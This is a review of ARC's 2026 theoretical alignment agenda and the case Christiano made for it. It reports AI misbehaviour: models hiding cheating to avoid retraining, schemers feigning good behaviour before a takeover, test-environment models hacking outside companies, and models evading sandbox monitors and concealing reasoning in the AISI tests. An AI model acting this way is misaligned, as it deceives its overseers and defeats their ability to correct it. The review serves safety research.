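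Nobody has explained the first-place entry, which took the lead after the organisers rescored the leaderboard and removed two entries with even lower scores. According to jamesrahenry, another entrant proved that in an idealised very wide network, no other fixed set of the same number of inputs, averaged with positive weights, could do noticeably better than the best evenly spread set. The leader's error was about a fifth of what such sets achieve. jamesrahenry infers that the entry probably adapts to each network in some way, and so uses the network's weights after all, but this is a guess, because the leader had published no method. An earlier edition, *A technique census of Phase 1*, warns that published write-ups are a heavily selected sample, since someone competing for the score prizes gains by staying silent. One participant counted 864 submissions that had beaten their own, nearly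 all of them undocumented.

These results don't refute the matching sampling principle, which is that a good mechanistic estimator exists, because contestants had only about six weeks to look for one. The results do count against ARC's narrower expectation for deep networks of moderate width, where even much-improved cumulant methods performed worse than plain sampling. They also raise the standard for mechanistic estimators, because the strongest form of ARC's conjecture requires them to match sampling with evenly spread inputs as well as with random ones.

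In an experiment described in jamesrahenry's summary, a participant gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer, which no real entry could know. Its score fell to about 0.55 × 10⁻⁷, which would beat the documented entries in the table but not the leader. Better tracking of low-order cumulants could therefore help the mechanistic methods a great deal at this depth, but it might not be enough to win.

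For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. The ratio of depth to width fell from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling. Measurements by jamesrahenry support this change. With a small compute budget, a simple cumulant method was about as accurate as plain sampling at a width of 256 and 32 layers, but at a width of 1,024 it was more accurate up to at least 48 layers.

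*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a Phase 2 entry, combines the two approaches in an estimate that is 75% covariance propagation and 25% sampling. Mixing helps because the two methods make different errors. If those errors are unrelated and sampling's mean squared error is three times as large, the mixture's error is a quarter lower than that of covariance propagation alone. The write-up reports an improvement of almost exactly that size over its baseline, using less than a tenth of the compute budget. This is evidence that reading the weights helps on these networks, and that adding some sampling still improves the estimate.

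The highest-ranked entries will not necessarily contain the ideas most useful to ARC. ARC set aside $30,000 across the two phases for the best algorithmic contributions, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling or finely tuned constants. According to a participant's message on the contest forum, the winners were due to be announced on 15 November, but AIcrowd does not appear to have published final results for either phase by early December 2026.

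## The case for the agenda as restated in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC in the summer of 2026, and by 22 July his personal website described him as its executive director. He explained the decision in the essay *Returning to ARC*, written after a July attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He planned to spend most of the next six months on ARC's research while still advising governments and AI developers.

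In September he also took on a role overseeing OpenAI, Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, said he had joined the Foundation's board and its safety and security committee, and had become a non-voting observer on the company's board.

He argues in his essay that an ambitious theory is worth working on, even when so much other safety work is urgent, because the usual methods may stop working. If they do, he considers ARC's method "the most promising single backup plan".

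### How existing methods might break down

Christiano's first worry is a model that has learned to avoid penalties rather than to behave well. A developer who catches it cheating will take back control and retrain it, so a capable enough model has a reason to keep the developer from finding out or from taking back control. His second worry is a model with long-term ambitions that behaves well in order to be deployed. He thinks training could drift towards such ambitions fairly easily, since the training data contain many examples of agents pursuing them.

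Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. One reader found this confusing, because the essay also says that today's models are not aligned. Christiano explained that methods "break down" when developers can no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. By that definition they haven't broken down yet, and he thinks developers could push them much further.

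Most current research, as he describes it, has one of three aims:

- **Steering generalisation.** Researchers study how details of training affect what a model learns, so that developers can adjust them. But very capable models might always learn "training-gaming", which means doing whatever training is most likely to reward, however developers set the details.
- **Preventing harm.** Monitors and controls can stop a takeover attempt from succeeding. They fail once people can't recognise a malicious action even when an AI adviser they don't trust points it out.
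- **Detecting misalignment.** Evaluations and interpretability can justify regulation or a pause, but they don't supply a remedy if the other methods have reached their limits.

He expects methods with the same aim to fail together. If three methods each had an independent 25% chance of failing, all three would fail less than 2% of the time. If they all depend on the same fact about how models generalise, they could all fail together 25% of the time. ARC's method is valuable as a backup because it doesn't depend on that fact.

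The other 70–80% is not all safe, because Christiano thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that developers will lose control anyway by applying them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. His overall probability of an AI takeover is also about 20–30%, but he says the match is partly a coincidence. Poor implementation may lead to a takeover even if existing methods could have worked, and if those methods break down, people may still avoid one by finding new methods or agreeing not to build AI they can't control.

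### Why prepare the backup now

If existing methods break down, developers could slow AI development while they look for others. Christiano expects this to give them months or years. He thinks even dramatic evidence of danger would probably not delay development by four years.

He also expects that period to be chaotic, with emergencies taking up most of people's attention. AI systems would help, but their conceptual work might be "slop" that looks good in the short term. Even very competent systems would struggle to divide a research problem among many copies and solve it within a few months, and people might not be able to check an unfamiliar solution quickly enough to trust it.

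ARC is trying to automate its research as fast as it can, and Christiano was recruiting someone to lead that effort. This makes the case for starting early less clear. If AI systems become good at ARC's kind of mathematics, they will speed up its present work, but they would also speed up a project that began later. Christiano's argument depends on AI systems becoming useful assistants well before people can hand the whole problem over to them.

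He doesn't expect researchers to learn much by waiting to see how the methods fail. A model that hacks Hugging Face to get a reward and one that tries to take over the US government could differ only in capability. In 2016, before transformers existed, he wrote an essay on "prosaic" AI alignment that guessed what powerful AI would look like. He thinks the essay describes the AI of 2026 well, and he expects the changes between now and broadly superhuman AI to be no larger than those of the past 10 years. If he is right, a theory of today's kind of network would still apply when people need it.

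### The two bets and their odds

ARC plans to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict what it will do elsewhere, and build those predictions into a better loss function. Christiano thinks the plan depends mainly on two bets.

Christiano bets that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which is close to the no-coincidence principle. For example, simulated billiard balls might gather on one side of the table, or a search program expected to solve 1% of random puzzles might solve 99%. In essentially every case like this, he says, people have eventually found an analysis that roughly agrees with the result. Neural networks are the exception so far. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random mathematics problems, but nobody can derive that rate from how the model works. Christiano thinks networks are more complicated than other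 computations but not different in kind, and that his bet is very likely to be right.

His riskier bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found thousands of phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated ones, and ARC hopes it can find their explanations too. Christiano gives this less than an even chance. ARC had already named the search for explanations as the likely main technical risk in 2022, and four years of work have made the problem more precise but have not solved it.

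The history of mathematics is also weaker support than it seems, because the patterns people notice by hand may mostly be ones simple enough for people to explain. Christiano remarked in 2022 that researchers tend to choose tractable problems. Gradient descent, by contrast, selects whatever lowers the loss, whether or not anyone could explain it.

| Estimate in 2026 | What it refers to |
|---|---|
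| 20–30% | Existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman |
| Very likely | Every computational phenomenon has a good explanation |
| Under 50% | Finding explanations for networks is tractable |
| About 10% | ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete |
| A couple of per cent | The share of takeover risk that ARC's work over the next few years removes, for example by cutting it from 20% to 19.6% |

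The 10% requires ARC to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions that sampling can't.

The last estimate, 2%, is a fraction of the existing risk, so in Christiano's example the risk of takeover falls by 0.4 percentage points. He doesn't show how he reached 2%. If success would halve the risk, a 10% chance of success would reduce it by 5% on average. Because somebody might have succeeded without ARC's current work, ARC's contribution would be smaller than that. The 2% is therefore plausible, but it depends on guesses that nobody can check.

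Christiano's other forecast is easier to test. If ARC's bet is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, or by about the summer of 2027. He told a reader that explaining the tiny AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. Another reader asked whether the network that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions would be a useful larger test. Christiano replied that explaining why its scores match the results of games played with random moves would be perhaps halfway to explaining a language model. He had promised to write more about why ARC might succeed, but on 12 November 2026 the newest post on ARC's own blog was still Mike Winer's overview from June.

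### Winer's pipeline

Winer's overview for ARC describes how the explanations would lead to an aligned model:

1. During training, a program detects each new structure as it appears in the model's weights.
2. It turns that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. The estimator uses the advice and a description of the likely inputs to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. This includes indirect routes, such as sabotaging the training of a newer model that then attempts a coup.
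4. Developers train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

As in the training scheme that ARC described in 2025, developers with a good enough estimator never need to see the model cause a catastrophe.

Winer also explains how the approach could deal with a model that knows more than its overseers, a problem Christiano's early proposals failed to solve. For example, a model might learn that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. The program would add this fact to the advice when the model learned it, so the estimator could take it into account even if no human knew it. Some people ask whether ARC is then just training a second model that it knows to be honest. Winer calls that description "very loosely correct".

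ARC has built working estimators mainly for random networks. It compares its goal to a proof by induction, in which results on random networks supply part of the base case. The inductive step is to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

Two other parts have had little attention. One is the use of real data, which is needed because some facts, such as how often users ask for homework help, can't be deduced. Winer would let developers learn such facts from samples, because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool people unless somebody has poisoned them. The model's parameters are different, since gradient descent may have shaped them to fool people.

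A simple case shows how sampling the data differs from sampling the model. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0, and a model fails whenever its input is above 3. The true failure rate is 0.135%. If developers run the model on 10,000 inputs and count the failures, their estimate will typically be off by about 27% of the true rate. If they use those inputs only to estimate the mean, and then calculate the failure rate from the model's structure, their estimate will typically be off by about 3%. Real inputs don't follow a known curve, and ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

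Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is deciding what to align a model to. The pipeline needs a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, though the function can be slow and impractical. He favours an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The function must also distinguish making the world better from persuading the user that it is better. Anomaly detection might help with this if ARC resumed work on it. Winer thinks ARC's tools could train a model towards such a target if they work at all, but says ARC won't be able to test this for years.

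### What changed between 2021 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano defended the worst-case standard mainly as an efficient way to search for a complete solution. In 2026 he also defends it as insurance. He argues that even if other methods will probably be enough, a small group should prepare for the case in which they aren't.

This is partly a change of emphasis, since he had said in 2022 that his research concentrated on cases where almost everything goes wrong. But it changes what ARC has to show. If theory is insurance, ARC only has to show that it has a reasonable chance of working when the other methods fail and is worth the resources it takes, rather than that it can compete with experiments as a general strategy for alignment.

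ARC's agenda takes few people compared with ordinary methods. ARC has five full-time researchers, while Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on "iterative alignment", or improving models by adjusting their outputs. According to Arb Research, iterative alignment assumes, among other things, that training a model to do what people want will also stop it doing what they don't want. Christiano's backup is meant for the case in which this assumption is false.

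He has also changed his mind about how the field should divide its effort, and an experimental researcher could agree with nearly all of his new view. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he writes that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and now thinks it should be the large majority of alignment work, with only "a bit of effort" spent on the most promising routes to fundamentally new methods.

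His 10% estimate and the 25–50% he gave in 2021 are for different outcomes. In 2021 he was estimating the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story. Such a strategy would look good on paper, and he expected years of testing to follow. The 10% is his estimate of the chance of having methods that work on real models before a deadline.

ARC still applies a worst-case test when it judges an algorithm. Christiano told a reader that ARC would check a proposal against a model deliberately trying to get a low loss, and against a schemer that wants a low loss only because it helps with a takeover. The algorithm passes the first case if it leads to good behaviour, and the second if it detects and penalises what the schemer would do outside training. He also expects ARC's methods to work even if every competitive form of reinforcement learning produces training-gaming.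 Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, an outside summary of the agenda, lists the worst case as the agenda's target.

Arb Research gives AI control the same label. Control researchers assume that an early powerful AI is trying to subvert their safety measures, and ask whether they can still get useful work from it. They would contain the misaligned model, whereas ARC wants to train the misalignment out of it. Control may therefore provide the time in which ARC's method would have to succeed.

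### Objections and replies

One commenter on Christiano's essay thought that no deployed alignment technique had any chance of scaling further. The commenter considered most of what companies call alignment to be reinforcement learning on tasks loosely connected with good behaviour. Recent security incidents seemed to have occurred at similar rates in all companies' models, even though some companies had invested much more in alignment than others. The commenter also complained that developers had taken weeks to notice that models in their test environments were hacking outside companies.

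Christiano replied that his definition of existing techniques includes adjusting the training tasks, training on documents about the intended behaviour, and running an AI monitor over a model's traffic. He was more optimistic than the commenter that these would help, but did not argue the point. The commenter accepted that such adjustments might be enough for superintelligence but thought the case for this was very weak. If the commenter is right, 20–30% is too low and a backup is worth more than Christiano claims, though ARC may also have less time to build it.

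Another commenter doubted that anyone could find alignment by examining a computation. An employee who follows an instruction literally may be helpful or negligent, depending on what the manager meant, what else has changed and who is affected. These facts are outside the employee's head. The commenter argued that a complete account of a model's computation likewise wouldn't show which of its features matter to people, but accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about well-defined properties, such as whether a system read data it shouldn't have.

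Christiano answered part of this in his replies to other readers. He agreed that an estimator would never show that a chess program isn't trying, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would be lower in games where the program isn't trying. Developers could similarly ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and that probability should rise sharply when a model begins a takeover attempt. People would still decide what counts as wrong, and the estimator would only predict what they would find.

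The approach fails if the AI takes over so cleverly that an investigation would find nothing. Christiano suggested asking instead what people would find if they shut down every AI at the most damning moment and then investigated. He thought an answer would give ARC most of what it wants, but called it "far from bulletproof". ARC would eventually have to return to the problem in its ELK research and define a hidden fact, such as the presence of a diamond, as the cause of certain patterns in what people observe. He has ideas about how to do this but no complete account, so the commenter's objection still applies to facts that people can't check.

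A third reader asked why a model that games its tests wouldn't also learn to game the explanation. Christiano answered that a deceptive model can copy a good model's behaviour in training but would still compute its answers differently, so a loss based on that computation could distinguish the two.

This holds only if the estimator stays accurate as the model changes. Training against an estimate favours any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that hide a danger without removing it. ARC would guard against this by updating the advice throughout training, but nobody has demonstrated that approach on a deceptive network.

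Other readers asked whether the agenda covers models that keep learning after release, or many agents interacting over long periods. One warned that a compact explanation of how an AI does something could help people build more capable AI cheaply. Christiano did not reply to these points. Developers would at least have to keep updating the advice for a model that keeps learning, which adds to the alignment tax.

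### Evidence on behavioural methods in 2026

Some of the year's evidence suggests that developers can steer generalisation. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' misbehaviour to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves, which is quite different from giving advice. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude also helped. When the researchers trained models directly on cases like those in the test, test scores improved but the results of separate audits did not.

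Changing the training material improved behaviour in situations the material didn't cover, which supports the approach that Christiano thinks might fail. But the researchers measured behaviour, and a model that recognised the tests could have produced the same results. The poor audit results after direct training also fit his warning that penalising specific failures may teach a model only to avoid those penalties.

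Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging about Anthropic's training, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The evidence on monitoring is worse. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. In the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Lindsey reports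 that this model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

These findings don't show that existing methods will fail, because the models are not broadly superhuman and the institute instructed them to escape. But developers rely on monitoring and tests to find out whether training worked. If those get weaker, even a training method that generalises well will be hard to trust. This strengthens the case for some way of checking a model's internals.

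Developers may still not need ARC's complete explanations. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work, but has moved towards research that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitors that read a model's internal activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change during 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Christiano thinks a full understanding is still worth pursuing and that ARC is significantly more likely to reach it than traditional interpretability research. The two teams' decisions leave ARC with fewer competitors, but also suggest that many people who have worked on the problem expect more from partial understanding in the next few years.
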